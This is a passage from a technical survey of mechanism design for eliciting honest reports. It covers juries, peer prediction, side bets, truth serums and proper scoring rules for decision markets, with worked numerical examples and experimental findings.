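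The remedy that reduces the firm's gain least is to refuse a quarter of the requests that combine a reported value of 6 with a cost of 1. A department with a low-value project faces a low cost with probability 0.8, so lying now gives it a 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.8 chance of getting the equipment, no better than honesty. A department with a high-value project usually faces a high cost, so the refusals rarely affect it. The firm gains 1.575 on average, compared with 1.5 if it always bought and 1.7 if it knew the value. When the cost is low, a department that reports a value of 3 now gets the equipment more often than one that reports 6.

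A planner who can verify claims has a simpler option. *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel, 2019) considers a planner who has a private signal related to the agent's information and can learn that information for certain at a cost. It finds that a transparent rule is best. If the signal is favourable enough, the agent gets what she wants. Otherwise the planner refuses her unless she appeals, and verifies every appeal. The planner gains nothing by keeping the signal secret.

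### Juries and peer evaluation

When several people want the same good, they may know more about one another than the planner does. Scientists can judge rival grant proposals, and villagers may know which neighbours most need aid. But each person can improve her chances by criticising the others. Niemeyer and Preusser (2024), in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, cite evidence of dishonest peer assessments in loan and promotion decisions and in laboratory experiments.

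Some models require honesty to be in an agent's interest whatever the others report. Since everyone wants the good, an agent's report must then never affect her own chance of getting it, though it may affect which of the others gets it. This rules out the cross-checking in Kattwinkel's model, which relies on what the agent expects the planner to know.

Requiring honesty to be each agent's best choice whatever the others report is a demanding standard. If the planner must give the good to one of two rivals, the first rival's chance can depend only on the second's report, and the second's only on the first's. The two chances add up to 1, so neither can depend on any report, and the planner learns nothing useful. Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) study two agents with opposed interests under a weaker standard, in which honesty only has to be best on average. Even then, the planner learns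 nothing useful if each rival has just two possible signals and these are correlated.

With more agents, the obvious solution is a jury. The planner appoints some agents as jurors, who can't receive the good, and they choose a recipient from the rest, whose reports don't count. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that a jury is the best design for two agents if the planner may keep the good, and for three if the planner must give it away. Otherwise, the planner can sometimes do better by counting everyone's reports and letting anyone receive the good.

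Suppose three colleagues sit in a circle and each knows whether the next one deserves a prize. Each deserves it with probability one half, independently of the others. A deserving winner is worth 1 to the planner, an undeserving one −1, and no winner 0. The best jury has one juror and one candidate, and its expected value is 0.5 because the candidate deserves the prize half the time.

Now suppose the planner gives the prize to a colleague if her neighbour vouches for her and nobody vouches for that neighbour. Exactly one person wins if one or two people vouch, and nobody wins if none or all three do. A deserving person therefore wins in six of the eight equally likely cases, for an expected value of 0.75. Nobody's own report affects whether she wins, so nobody gains by lying. No rule with this property does better here.

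Finding the best rule is much harder in general. If the planner promises an agent the good when the others make certain reports, the promise must hold whatever she reports, so the planner can't use her information in those cases. Each promise conflicts with some promises to other agents. Sometimes seven promises form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. The planner can keep at most three of them without lotteries, but can use lotteries to keep each of the seven with probability one half, which adds up to three and a half.

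Lotteries like this can be part of the best design once there are three agents and one has at least three possible signals. Finding the best design that uses no lotteries is NP-hard for three or more agents, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Niemeyer and Preusser conclude that the best rules have no simple description.

One proposal for large groups uses a simpler rule. The planner ranks agents by what the others say about them and sets a bar, such as the top 10%. The planner then draws one of the ranks above the bar at random and gives the good to the agent who holds it, but only if she would still be above the bar whatever she had said about her rivals. Otherwise the planner keeps the good.

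If 20 of 200 applicants rank above the bar and nobody's report can move her own rank by more than three places, everyone in the top 17 passes the check, so the planner gives the good away at least 85% of the time. A lower bar would raise that figure but admit weaker winners. As the group grows and each person's influence on her own rank shrinks, the rule becomes nearly as good as the best one. A jury also does well in a large group whose members are interchangeable, both as judges and as candidates.

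These rules assume that agents care only about their own chances. If they also want their friends to win, the planner must stop their reports from affecting their friends' chances too. If two agents can collude by agreeing to lie and sharing whatever they gain, only a rule that ignores every report is safe.

### Learning from the mechanism itself

An agent can also learn from how the planner treats her over time. In Doval and Smolin's earlier example, a seller who knew whether demand was high could collect a buyer's full value, but only once. Their concept of calibrated mechanism design describes what a planner can achieve when the mechanism stays in place.

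Here the planner knows the state and the agents don't. Suppose an agent could try every possible report many times. She would learn how likely each outcome is after each report, and from that she could infer something about the state. A mechanism is calibrated if she is still willing to take part and report honestly when she knows these chances from the start.

If the state doesn't affect the agents' own payoffs, the planner gains nothing by keeping it secret. The best calibrated mechanism does exactly as well as telling everyone the state and then using the best mechanism for that state. In the example, the seller charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, and earns 0.58 on average, compared with 0.75 from the one-time scheme.

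When the state matters to the agent, hiding part of it can help the planner. Doval and Smolin show that, with a single agent, every calibrated mechanism is equivalent to a two-stage mechanism in which the planner first reveals something about the state, then offers terms that depend only on the agent's report.

In the second example, a product is equally likely to be of type L or type R. Three equally likely kinds of buyer value type L at 1, 2 and 3 and type R at 2, 2 and 1. If buyers know the type, the best price is 2 and the seller earns 1.33 on average. If they don't know the type, the best price is 1.5, which everyone pays, so the seller earns 1.5. The seller does better by disclosing type L half the time when the product is type L, and saying nothing when it is type R. When the seller says nothing, buyers believe the product is type R with probability 2/3, so the three kinds value it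 at 5/3, 2 and 5/3. They all buy at 5/3, which raises the seller's average revenue to 1.58.

The same reasoning applies to the health authority that recommends a bad vaccine a third of the time. If it made a new random choice about the same vaccine every year, people would notice whether it recommended the vaccine every year or only in some years, and would soon know the vaccine's quality. If it chose at random once and kept to the result, later years would reveal nothing new. The authority could then still give out as many doses as in the one-time case, provided that people learned only from its recommendations. In practice they would also see side effects, but agents in Doval and Smolin's model learn from what they are given, not from how it turns out.

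A planner could also respond to an agent's past reports. Doval and Smolin show that this lets the planner punish an agent whose reports, over time, don't match the known frequencies of types. It doesn't make the state easier to hide, and where the planner can charge money, it does no better than a fixed calibrated mechanism.

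## Paying for a report by comparing it with other reports

A planner who can pay people has more options than one who can only ration copies or impose waits. If the object's quality will eventually become known, the planner can pay people for accurate reports, as the next section discusses. But the quality often stays unknown, as when surgeons discard a kidney or a funder rejects a research proposal. The planner can then compare each person's report with other people's reports instead of with the truth. Everyone's signal depends on the same quality, so an agent can infer something about the others' signals from her own. In the running example, an agent with a good signal thinks another agent has a good signal with probability 0.60, while an agent with a bad signal puts that probability at 0.44.

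### Paying for a match

Suppose agents care only about money. The planner asks each one privately for her signal and pays her 1 if her report matches that of another agent, picked at random. With a prior of 0.5 and signals of precision 0.7, an agent with a good signal believes that the object is good with probability 0.7. The other agent therefore has a good signal with probability

$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58.$$

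If the other agent is honest, she expects 0.58 from telling the truth and 0.42 from lying, whether her signal is good or bad.

The rule fails when the prior is 0.9. An agent with a bad signal still thinks the object is good with probability 0.79, so she expects the other agent to say "good" with probability 0.618 and says "good" herself. At this precision the rule is truthful only for priors between 0.3 and 0.7. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so a reward for agreement leads her to hide what happened.

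### Scoring the forecast behind the report

Their remedy, peer prediction, turns each report into a forecast of another agent's report and pays for the quality of that forecast. The payment uses a strictly proper scoring rule, whose expected value is highest only for an honest forecast. At a prior of 0.9, a report of "good" implies a probability of 0.682 that the other agent will say "good", and a report of "bad" implies 0.618. One such rule is the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, counting the other agent's report as 1 if it is "good" and 0 if not.

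| Her report | Implied forecast | Score if the other says "good" | Score if the other says "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.682 | 0.899 | 0.535 |
| "Bad" | 0.618 | 0.854 | 0.619 |

Saying "bad" instead of "good" costs her 0.045 if the other agent says "good" and earns her an extra 0.083 if he says "bad". With a bad signal, she thinks he will say "bad" with probability 0.382, so honesty pays slightly more on average. In effect, the planner still pays for matches but pays more for a match on the less expected answer. The agent only has to report her signal, and the planner works out the forecast.

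Her gain from honesty is only about 0.004, so even a small motive to lie would outweigh it. The planner can strengthen the incentive by multiplying every payment by the same positive number, since this keeps a proper scoring rule proper. If agents might gain 0.1 by lying in either direction, the planner has to multiply the scores by about 24. Without the part of the payment that depends only on the other agent's report, the planner then pays 1.09 for a match on "good", 2.03 for a match on "bad" and nothing otherwise. An honest agent receives 0.75 on average, which is what the planner spends to offset a possible gain of 0.1 from lying.

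Miller and colleagues use the same scaling to pay for effort, since an agent who has examined the object makes better forecasts than one who guesses. With three or more agents, the planner can also balance the budget by charging each agent the amount it pays another agent, whose score she can't influence. If agents report in turn, the planner can compare each report with the next, but the last agent has no successor and therefore no reason to be honest. The agent before her then can't count on being compared with an honest report, so she loses her reason to be honest too, and so on back to the first agent. To prevent this, the planner keeps the last few reports secret until all of them are in, then compares each with the next and the last with the first of that group.

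### Side bets

Peer prediction pays people only for their information. Economists had already used the same correlation between people's information to make them report honestly when they also want the object. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988), which builds on their 1985 work, identifies when a seller whose bidders know something about one another can earn as much as if she knew what each bidder was willing to pay.

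The method attaches a side bet to each report, with a payoff that depends on what others report. On average, an agent who tells the truth breaks even and one who lies loses money. The planner makes the bet large enough that no lie is worthwhile.

Such payments solve the problem from the start of the report, where twenty-five people compete for one object and the planner gives it to a random yes-voter if most say "good". If the others are honest, an agent with a bad signal gains about 0.018 by saying "good". Suppose everyone who says "good" must also bet on the report of one other agent, winning 0.046 if he says "good" and losing 0.068 if he says "bad". Someone with a good signal expects him to say "good" with probability 0.596, so she breaks even on the bet. Someone with a bad signal expects him to say "good" with probability 0.4375, so she loses 0.018 on average, which cancels her gain from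 lying. Honesty is now an equilibrium, the decision is right 98% of the time, and the bets cost the planner nothing on average.

The bets work only if agents can lose money. If they can't, the planner must give each agent with a bad signal at least the 0.018 she could get by lying, for an average total of about 0.21. A flat payment to each agent who reports "bad" does this without comparing any reports.

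The required stakes also depend on how strongly the signals are correlated. If a lie would gain an agent *G*, the difference between winning and losing the bet must be at least

$$\frac{G}{P(\text{other good}\mid\text{good signal})-P(\text{other good}\mid\text{bad signal})}.$$

With a prior of 0.5, the denominator is (2*q* − 1)², so the stakes must be about 6 times the gain from lying when *q* = 0.7 and 2,500 times when *q* = 0.51. The required stakes grow without limit as signals approach pure noise.

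As long as different signals lead to different beliefs about the others' reports, a large enough multiple of a proper score makes almost any decision rule truthful. Leaving agents with no profit also requires that no signal give an agent beliefs about the others that are a weighted average of those her other signals give her, because a bet that breaks even at the average can't lose money at every belief being averaged. When the object is either good or bad and agents' errors are independent, this condition fails if an agent can have three signals of different strengths, since the middle one always leads to a weighted average of the beliefs from the other two. Sato and Shirakawa, whose agents can hold any belief in a range, note that the correlation in their model isn't rich enough for the standard result.

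Full extraction also fails if agents are averse to risk or can lose only a limited amount, a result that Amarante (2002), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits to Robert. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace full extraction to the assumption that an agent's beliefs about others determine her own preferences. That assumption fails if two agents both have bad signals but only one would earn a commission from adoption. They make the same predictions about everyone else, so no side bet can tell them apart. The planner can still make both honest by setting the stakes high enough for the more tempted one, but can't work out how much each would pay.

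### When each agent knows little that the others don't

The stakes can also be small when an agent would gain little by lying. McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, call an agent informationally small if her report hardly changes the estimate of the state once the others have reported. They show that the conflict between honesty and efficiency almost disappears if every agent is small enough.

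Suppose a committee decides by majority whether to adopt the running example's object, and each member gains 0.4 from adoption regardless of its quality. If the others are honest, a member with a bad signal gains by lying only when the others' reports are tied. The planner attaches the same kind of side bet to every "good" report.

| Committee size | Chance that the others tie | Gain from lying | Stakes per member | Stakes for the whole committee |
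|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 51 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

As the committee grows, each member's influence shrinks, but her signal predicts the next member's just as well. Larger committees therefore need smaller bets, even when the bets are added up across members. McLean and Postlewaite's later paper, *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility with Aggregate Uncertainty*, explains that the 2002 result assumes the agents' combined information nearly determines the state, and extends the analysis to cases where it doesn't.

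### Equilibria in which nobody says anything useful

All these results show that honesty is an equilibrium, but other equilibria exist. If everyone else always says "good", an agent who is paid for matching other reports should say "good" too. Under the quadratic score at a prior of 0.9, agents who always say "good" earn 0.90 each, while honest agents earn 0.78 on average.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on the method, with 1,988 players in 861 games. Players imagined visiting a house that gave out mostly M&M's or mostly gummy bears. Each privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind they claimed to have, and the clown paid them according to how their claims compared. The same players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of earlier claims.

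In the first version, which had three players, the average payment was $0.91 a round when everyone was honest and $1.50 when everyone always claimed M&M's. The share of games in which all three always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Paying the same for either kind of match didn't help, and in 36% of games players settled on always claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet.

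Two further versions used four players and payments that made identical claims unattractive. In one, players earned 0.15 for unanimous claims and 0.50 for honesty. Few groups settled on a single answer, but none settled on honesty. In the other version, more than half of the players chose almost at random. When players played alone for a flat 0.90 a round, two thirds were honest throughout.

Flat pay had an advantage here because the players had no reason to lie and honesty took no effort. Roth's *Paying for the Truth* reports a field experiment in which respondents did have a reason to lie. Those who were not paid for accuracy lied in favour of family and friends. Payments improved the reports, and a peer-based rule did about as well as the alternative. Honesty also appeared to earn respondents the most under one peer-based rule, the robust Bayesian truth serum. A planner therefore has more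 to gain from these payments when agents have a motive to lie or would not otherwise bother to look.

The planner can also balance the budget, so that payments among the agents sum to zero and the group as a whole can't profit by colluding on uninformative reports. Miller and colleagues also suggest waiting until everyone has reported and then choosing at random whose reports to compare, which makes it harder for pairs to collude.

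If agents judge several objects of independent quality, the planner can use a rule called correlated agreement. It pays 1 when two agents agree about the same object and subtracts 1 when one agent's report on that object matches the other's report on a different object. Always saying "good" then earns exactly 0. At a prior of 0.9, honest agents agree 58% of the time about the same object and 55% of the time across objects, so they earn 0.029 on average.

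### Risk and differing priors

An agent who wants a bonus or a top grade may not care about her average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that this undermines the peer truth serum, which pays an agent for matching another agent's report, in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. If the prior that the object is good is 0.9 and each signal is correct with probability 0.7, a match on "bad" pays 2.94 and a match on "good" pays 1.52. An honest agent gets the top payment 13% of the time. An agent who always says "bad" gets it 34% of the time, although her average payment is lower.

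The standard remedy, which Miller and colleagues also discuss, is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Every agent who prefers winning to losing then wants the highest expected score. Zhang and colleagues show that this works for any payoff that rises with the score, but the lottery adds noise, so differences in effort show up less clearly. For yes-or-no questions, they propose enforced agreement instead. The planner fixes in advance how many "yes" and "no" answers an agent's reports will contain and randomly flips any excess answers, so over-reporting the common answer brings no benefit. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes paying for agreement between rankings. In its simulations, honest ranking gave agents a better distribution of payments than random ranking.

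The assumption of a shared prior is a bigger difficulty. If the planner computes forecasts from a prior of 0.9, an agent does best by reporting honestly only if her own prior lies between 0.75 and 0.94. With a prior of 0.95, she reports "good" even after a bad signal, because the planner's forecast for a "good" report is closer to what she expects. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, or asking agents for theirs before they see the object. They also warn that an agent who knows something extra about how the next person will judge the object, such as an employee who knows her boss's tastes, will partly report what she thinks that person will say.

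Bayesian truth serums, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, avoid some of this by also asking agents to predict the others' answers. But the answers alone may not be enough to combine what people know. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, imagine three equally likely hypotheses. One expert has ruled out the first and another the second, so their combined evidence proves the third. If they answer honestly, each gives the third a probability of one half. If they wrongly believe that they have the same evidence, they will stay at one half however often the planner publishes their answers and asks again.

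Truth serums are hard to test. Lehmann (2024) reviewed this literature, found that most of the mechanisms are too complicated to explain to research subjects, and suggested testing simpler ones.

### Paying people to side with the majority

The simplest rule to explain is to reward agents who agree with the majority. Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024), in *Truth by Consensus*, tested it when everyone knew the truth. Each of their 120 subjects saw the same side of a coin and reported heads or tails, and the majority report determined what everyone earned. When most of a group stood to gain from a false report, the majority reported the truth between 0% and 25% of the time. An extra dollar for agreeing with the majority made false reports more common. The minority who had nothing else to gain from the lie made false reports about 60% of the time when going along with it earned them 1 dollar.

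Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, ask whether adjusting the payments could keep people honest. Agents on the majority side share a reward, and the others share a penalty. Each agent either reports her signal or skips the work and gives the answer that the prior favours. The ratio of reward to penalty must be high enough for honest agents to take part. But if agents who follow the prior collect more of the reward than honest agents do, raising the ratio makes honesty less attractive, so the ratio also has an upper limit.

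Adjusting the ratio restores honest reporting when four of ten agents follow the prior, signals are wrong 10% of the time and the prior is 0.3. No ratio works when five of eleven agents follow the prior and signals are wrong 45% of the time. Chen and Golab assume that a majority is honest, so their results don't rule out an equilibrium in which everyone follows the prior.

*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) studies paid representatives who vote on changes to a blockchain, a shared digital ledger governed by its users. Representatives care only about their pay, choose how much effort to spend studying a proposal, and should vote for the verdict they think more likely to be right. At a prior of 0.9, a representative with a signal of precision 0.7 should vote "good" whatever her signal. If all of an expert's colleagues are like this, they always vote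 "good", so comparing her vote with theirs reveals nothing. No payment rule can then make the expert strictly prefer to vote "good" after a good signal and "bad" after a bad one. Peer prediction avoids this problem by asking agents for their signals instead of their verdicts.

When everyone's signal is strong enough to change her vote, the planner can pay only the winning side, and only if it includes more than half of the representatives. Each representative then strictly prefers to vote for what she believes, although equilibria in which everyone votes the same way may still exist.

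A fixed budget also limits the value of a large committee. If representatives share it equally and the cost of effort is proportional to the effort, doubling their number halves how much studying each can be paid to do. The extra votes don't make up for the weaker signals, so a very large committee does barely better than following the prior. Beccuti and Schneider note that their result doesn't rule out spending the budget on a few well-informed representatives instead.

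## Paying for forecasts when only the chosen option's result is seen

Sometimes the truth about an option becomes known, as when a borrower repays a loan or new software fails. The planner can then ask agents for probabilities and pay them for accuracy. This works well for events that forecasts don't affect, such as tomorrow's weather, but it can go badly wrong when the forecasts also determine which result is observed.

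### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every dishonest forecast earns less on average than the honest one, as in peer prediction. It is merely proper if a dishonest forecast can earn as much on average but never more. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat payment of $5 is proper but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

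The quadratic score in the peer prediction example was 1 minus the squared error. A common variant subtracts the squared error twice, so that a forecast *p* of success earns

$$S(p,\text{success})=1-2(1-p)^2,\qquad S(p,\text{failure})=1-2p^2.$$

An agent who believes that the probability is *q* then expects

$$1-2q(1-q)-2(q-p)^2.$$

Her forecast appears only in the last term, which is zero if she is honest. The penalty for small errors is mild. For example, a forecast off by 0.1 costs her 0.02.

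Every proper rule comes from a convex function *G*, where *G*(*q*) is what an honest agent with belief *q* expects to earn:

$$S(p,\text{success})=G(p)+(1-p)\,G'(p),\qquad S(p,\text{failure})=G(p)-p\,G'(p).$$

With these payments, an agent who believes *q* and forecasts *p* expects to receive *G*(*p*) + (*q* − *p*)*G*′(*p*), which is the height at *q* of the tangent to *G* at *p*. Because *G* is convex, its tangents never rise above it, so she can expect at most *G*(*q*), which she gets by forecasting *q*. If *G* has no straight stretches, any other forecast gives her a lower expected payment.

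For the quadratic score, *G*(*p*) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 at even odds and rises to 1 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. An agent therefore earns more when the event is easier to predict. This is harmless as long as she can't influence which event the planner scores.

### Steering the choice

Suppose a planner can take option A or option B but not both. The agent believes that A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The planner asks her to forecast both, takes the option with the higher forecast, and pays her the quadratic score for that forecast alone.

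If the forecaster reports honestly, the planner takes A and she expects 0.52. If she instead reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the planner takes B and she expects 0.82. The planner's chance of success drops from 0.6 to 0.1. Her record will still look excellent, because her forecast for B was right and nobody will test the one for A. Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010.

With two options, the forecaster gains by steering the planner to the worse one whenever their probabilities of success add up to less than 1, because the worse option is then further from even odds. If every option is unlikely to succeed, as with risky research projects, she steers the planner to the worst of them. If every option is likely to succeed, the best one is also the easiest to predict, so she has no reason to steer the planner away from it.

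*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes rules that reward agents for accurate forecasts of only the chosen option from rules that also reward accurate forecasts of the other options. Some of the repairs below reward accuracy only for the chosen option, which may be all the planner needs.

### Paying more for success

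Othman and Sandholm's own fix was to make the score asymmetric, so that the agent earns more when the planner does better. One such rule uses *G*(*p*) = *p*², which pays 2*p* − *p*² after a success and −*p*² after a failure. The agent now expects to earn 0.36 if the planner takes A and 0.01 if the planner takes B, so she wants the planner to take A and maximizes her expected payment by forecasting A accurately. Her forecast for B can be any number below 0.6 without changing that payment. The planner learns which option is best and how good it is, but not whether the choice was close.

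Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, explain why this works by treating the score as a sale of shares. Each share pays 1 if the chosen option succeeds. Under the asymmetric rule, an agent who forecasts *p* in effect buys 2*p* shares for a total of *p*². The price per share rises as she buys, so she stops when it reaches what she thinks a share is worth. Her forecast for A is 0.6, so she buys 1.2 shares for 0.36.

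Interpreting the score as a holding of shares also explains the steering. Under the ordinary quadratic score, a forecast of *p* is equivalent to holding 4*p* − 2 shares. A forecast of 0.1 for B means holding −1.6 shares, which is a bet against the option the planner is about to take. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule that makes honest recommendations best for the agent must give or sell her shares in the planner's project, at prices that don't depend on the option. The rule can never let her bet against the project. The same ban applies when the planner consults several experts.

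They also show that such a rule can give the agent a strict reason to be honest only about the best option and its expected payoff. Suppose the best option is equally likely to lead to any of ten results, while another option is certain to lead to a bad result. If the planner pays a quadratic score for forecasting the exact result, the agent expects 0.1 from recommending the best option and 1 from recommending the bad one.

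The planner can also skip the forecasts for the other options and ask only for a recommendation, for example by offering one agent a percentage of the realised profit. Chen and colleagues show which planners can get honest recommendations with some payment of this kind. Any planner who maximises an expected value can, but one who would rather toss a coin between two equally deserving candidates than pick one can't, because the payments always make some single option at least as attractive to the agent as a mixture.

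Some field evidence supports paying by results. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) cites a scheme in West Bengal in which local agents chose borrowers and earned more when the borrowers repaid. Repayment was higher than under group lending in the same region, though the two schemes may have differed in other ways.

A firm with a profit to divide can easily sell shares, but a health authority would first have to assign a numerical value to every result it cares about.

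Whether a flat fee for rejected options works also depends on the planner's threshold for acceptance. York and colleagues consider a lender who grants a loan if the forecast probability of repayment exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the lender pays nothing after a refusal, an agent who puts the probability at 0.5 will claim slightly more than 0.6, because she then expects a score of 0.48 instead of nothing. A flat fee of 0.52 for refused loans removes this incentive. But if the threshold is 0.3, the matching fee is 0.58, and an agent whose belief lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 would rather have the fee than the score, so the lender would lose many profitable loans.

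Their solution, which they take from Robert Winkler, moves the lowest point of *G* to the lender's threshold *c*. If the lender makes the loan, the agent receives

$$\frac{\ln(p/c)}{\ln(1/c)}\ \text{after repayment},\qquad \frac{\ln\big((1-p)/(1-c)\big)}{\ln(1/c)}\ \text{after default},$$

and she receives nothing if the lender refuses. This also mends the simplest case from the start of the report, where the planner consults one agent about the running example's object. With a threshold of one half, an agent with a good signal forecasts 0.74 and expects 0.17. An agent with a bad signal would expect −0.43 from the same forecast, so she admits to 0.34 and the planner withholds the object. An agent who forecasts 0.74 loses 0.95 if the object turns out bad. If agents can't pay, the planner can add 0.95 to every payment, including the payment for a withheld object.

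### Taking every option with some probability

A planner who wants honest forecasts for all the options must be willing to try all of them. Chen, Kash and colleagues give a short proof in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Suppose two agents are certain that the planner will not choose option B, and their beliefs differ only about B. Since B never produces a result, any report earns both agents the same amount on average. The same report is therefore best for both, and it misstates the beliefs of at least one of them.

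The converse also holds. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the planner can divide the score by the probability of the option taken. An option taken one time in ten then counts ten times as much when it is chosen, so the agent expects the sum of her scores for all the options, whatever the planner's probabilities are. Chen and colleagues compare this with an overworked teaching assistant who grades one question from each exam. If every question might be graded, and the unlikely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

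Suppose the planner takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The chance of success is now 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so honesty costs 0.05. The agent's payments are:

| Option taken | Probability | Payment after success | Payment after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.1 | −6.2 | 9.8 |

An honest agent expects 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34. If she instead rates A at 0, the planner usually picks B, but she expects only 0.62 because her false forecast for A loses her 0.72 on average.

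Taking B only 1% of the time lowers the chance of success by just 0.005, but the payments for B grow to −62 and 98. The worst-case cost grows without limit as the probability of taking B shrinks. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a budget and working out the probability from it. If the planner can spend at most 20 on one agent and the top score for B is 0.98, the planner must take B with a probability of at least 0.049, which lowers the chance of success by about 0.025. Scaling down all the scores would also save money, but it would weaken the penalty for a careless forecast by the same factor. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the risk of such payments to a third party.

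Their 2014 paper extends the result. With a single agent, whose report determines the probabilities, a strictly proper rule can exclude an option after some forecasts. But such forecasts are so sparse that a tiny change to any of them can give every option a positive probability again. The planner also needn't announce the probabilities in advance, as long as the agents know that no option has a probability of zero and that the planner will adjust the scores to match the probabilities.

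The more serious objection is that nobody may believe the planner's promise to choose at random. A manager who has just learned that one of two job candidates is clearly worse won't want to hire that candidate one time in ten. Chen and colleagues concede that such a promise isn't credible, and think decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone uses them in practice. If the agents expect the manager to ignore the random draw, they lose their reason to be honest about the worse candidate. Random choice is more believable when an outsider conducts the draw, or when the options are similar enough that choosing the worse one does little harm.

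### Scoring something the planner always sees

The planner can avoid random choice by scoring the agents on something that becomes known whatever the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes a signal that the planner holds privately. The agents forecast this signal, and the planner scores them against it and then always takes the best option.

In the running example, suppose the planner's own signal has precision 0.7. Agents' forecasts of it are then the same as their forecasts of another agent's signal, 0.60 after seeing a good signal and 0.44 after seeing a bad one. The planner can convert a forecast *f* back into a belief about the object with the formula (*f* − 0.3)/0.4, which gives 0.74 and 0.34.

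The incentive is weaker because the forecasts are closer together. Pretending to have the other signal lowers an agent's expected quadratic score by 0.05, compared with 0.31 if the planner could score her on the object's true quality. The ratio is (2*q* − 1)², so with *q* = 0.7 the planner needs stakes about six times as large to create the same incentive.

A planner without a signal can get one from an agent. One version gives a single adviser a share of the planner's gain, so she wants the best decision and reports her signal honestly. The other agents then forecast the adviser's signal. Another version uses peer prediction on two agents, whose signals serve the same purpose without waiting for a result. In simulations with two options, a planner who used her own signal, and signals that were right two thirds of the time, agents that learned by trial and error performed about as well as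 a calculation based on everybody's signals. All the versions assume that errors are independent and that nobody colludes, and a planner with her own signal must report it truthfully even when this increases what she pays.

Agents must also have little influence over the proxy. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies paid advice that a language model or another judge evaluates after reading it. The advice should influence the decision, but an adviser who can also sway the judge partly determines her own payment. If she can shift the judge's verdict by a probability of at most ε, and the verdict can change her payment by at most *L*, her gain from honesty shrinks by at most 2*L*ε. In the example, that gain is 0.05 and payments vary by at most 0.38, so the bound guarantees honesty only if she can shift the planner's signal by less than about 6.5 percentage points.

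### Sealed forecasts

Chen and colleagues' proof concerns an agent who can foresee that the planner won't take an option. If several agents report at the same time, none of them can be sure what the planner will do, even if the planner follows a fixed rule. York and colleagues use this uncertainty in their lending model. Several people who know a borrower each privately forecast the chance of repayment, and the lender makes the loan if the average forecast is above a threshold.

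Each recommender's score uses a personal threshold, which is the lowest forecast from her that would still have led to a loan, given the others' forecasts. If the lender's threshold is 0.5 and the two other recommenders forecast 0.7 and 0.6, hers is 0.2. If she believes the probability is 0.4, she expects a score of 0.07 from reporting honestly, although she would have refused the loan herself. She doesn't know her personal threshold when she reports, so if there is some chance that the others' forecasts would be enough for a loan on their own, every false forecast lowers her expected score.

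The method fails if the lender can't lend to everyone who qualifies. York and colleagues give an example with one loan and two borrowers.

| | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Borrower 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If everyone is honest, borrower 1 gets the loan and recommender 2 expects 0.07. If she rates borrower 1 at 0, the loan goes to borrower 2 and she expects 0.17. She again gains by steering the loan, because the two borrowers now compete for it.

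Their remedy pays each recommender a fixed amount for a repaid loan, one third in this example, whatever she forecast. It then charges her for any loss that her report causes the others, judged by their own forecasts. This follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard auction design. Suppose the lender has no minimum threshold. If recommender 2 is honest, borrower 1 gets the loan, as he would have without her, so she pays no charge and expects 0.133. If she rates him at 0, she expects 0.283 from borrower 2's repayment but pays a charge of 0.167, which leaves her with 0.117.

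This lender never has to make a loan at random, provided that beliefs could fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and no recommender's forecast has too much weight in the average. A larger weakness is that averaging can understate the combined evidence. In the running example, three agents with good signals would each forecast 0.74, so the average would also be 0.74, but the probability given all their evidence is 0.94. The model also assumes that a recommender would not change her forecast after learning what the others think, which is unreasonable if they all have evidence about the same fact. York and colleagues reported in 2021 that a first trial with 100 agricultural borrowers was under way in Uganda.

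### Making forecasters compete

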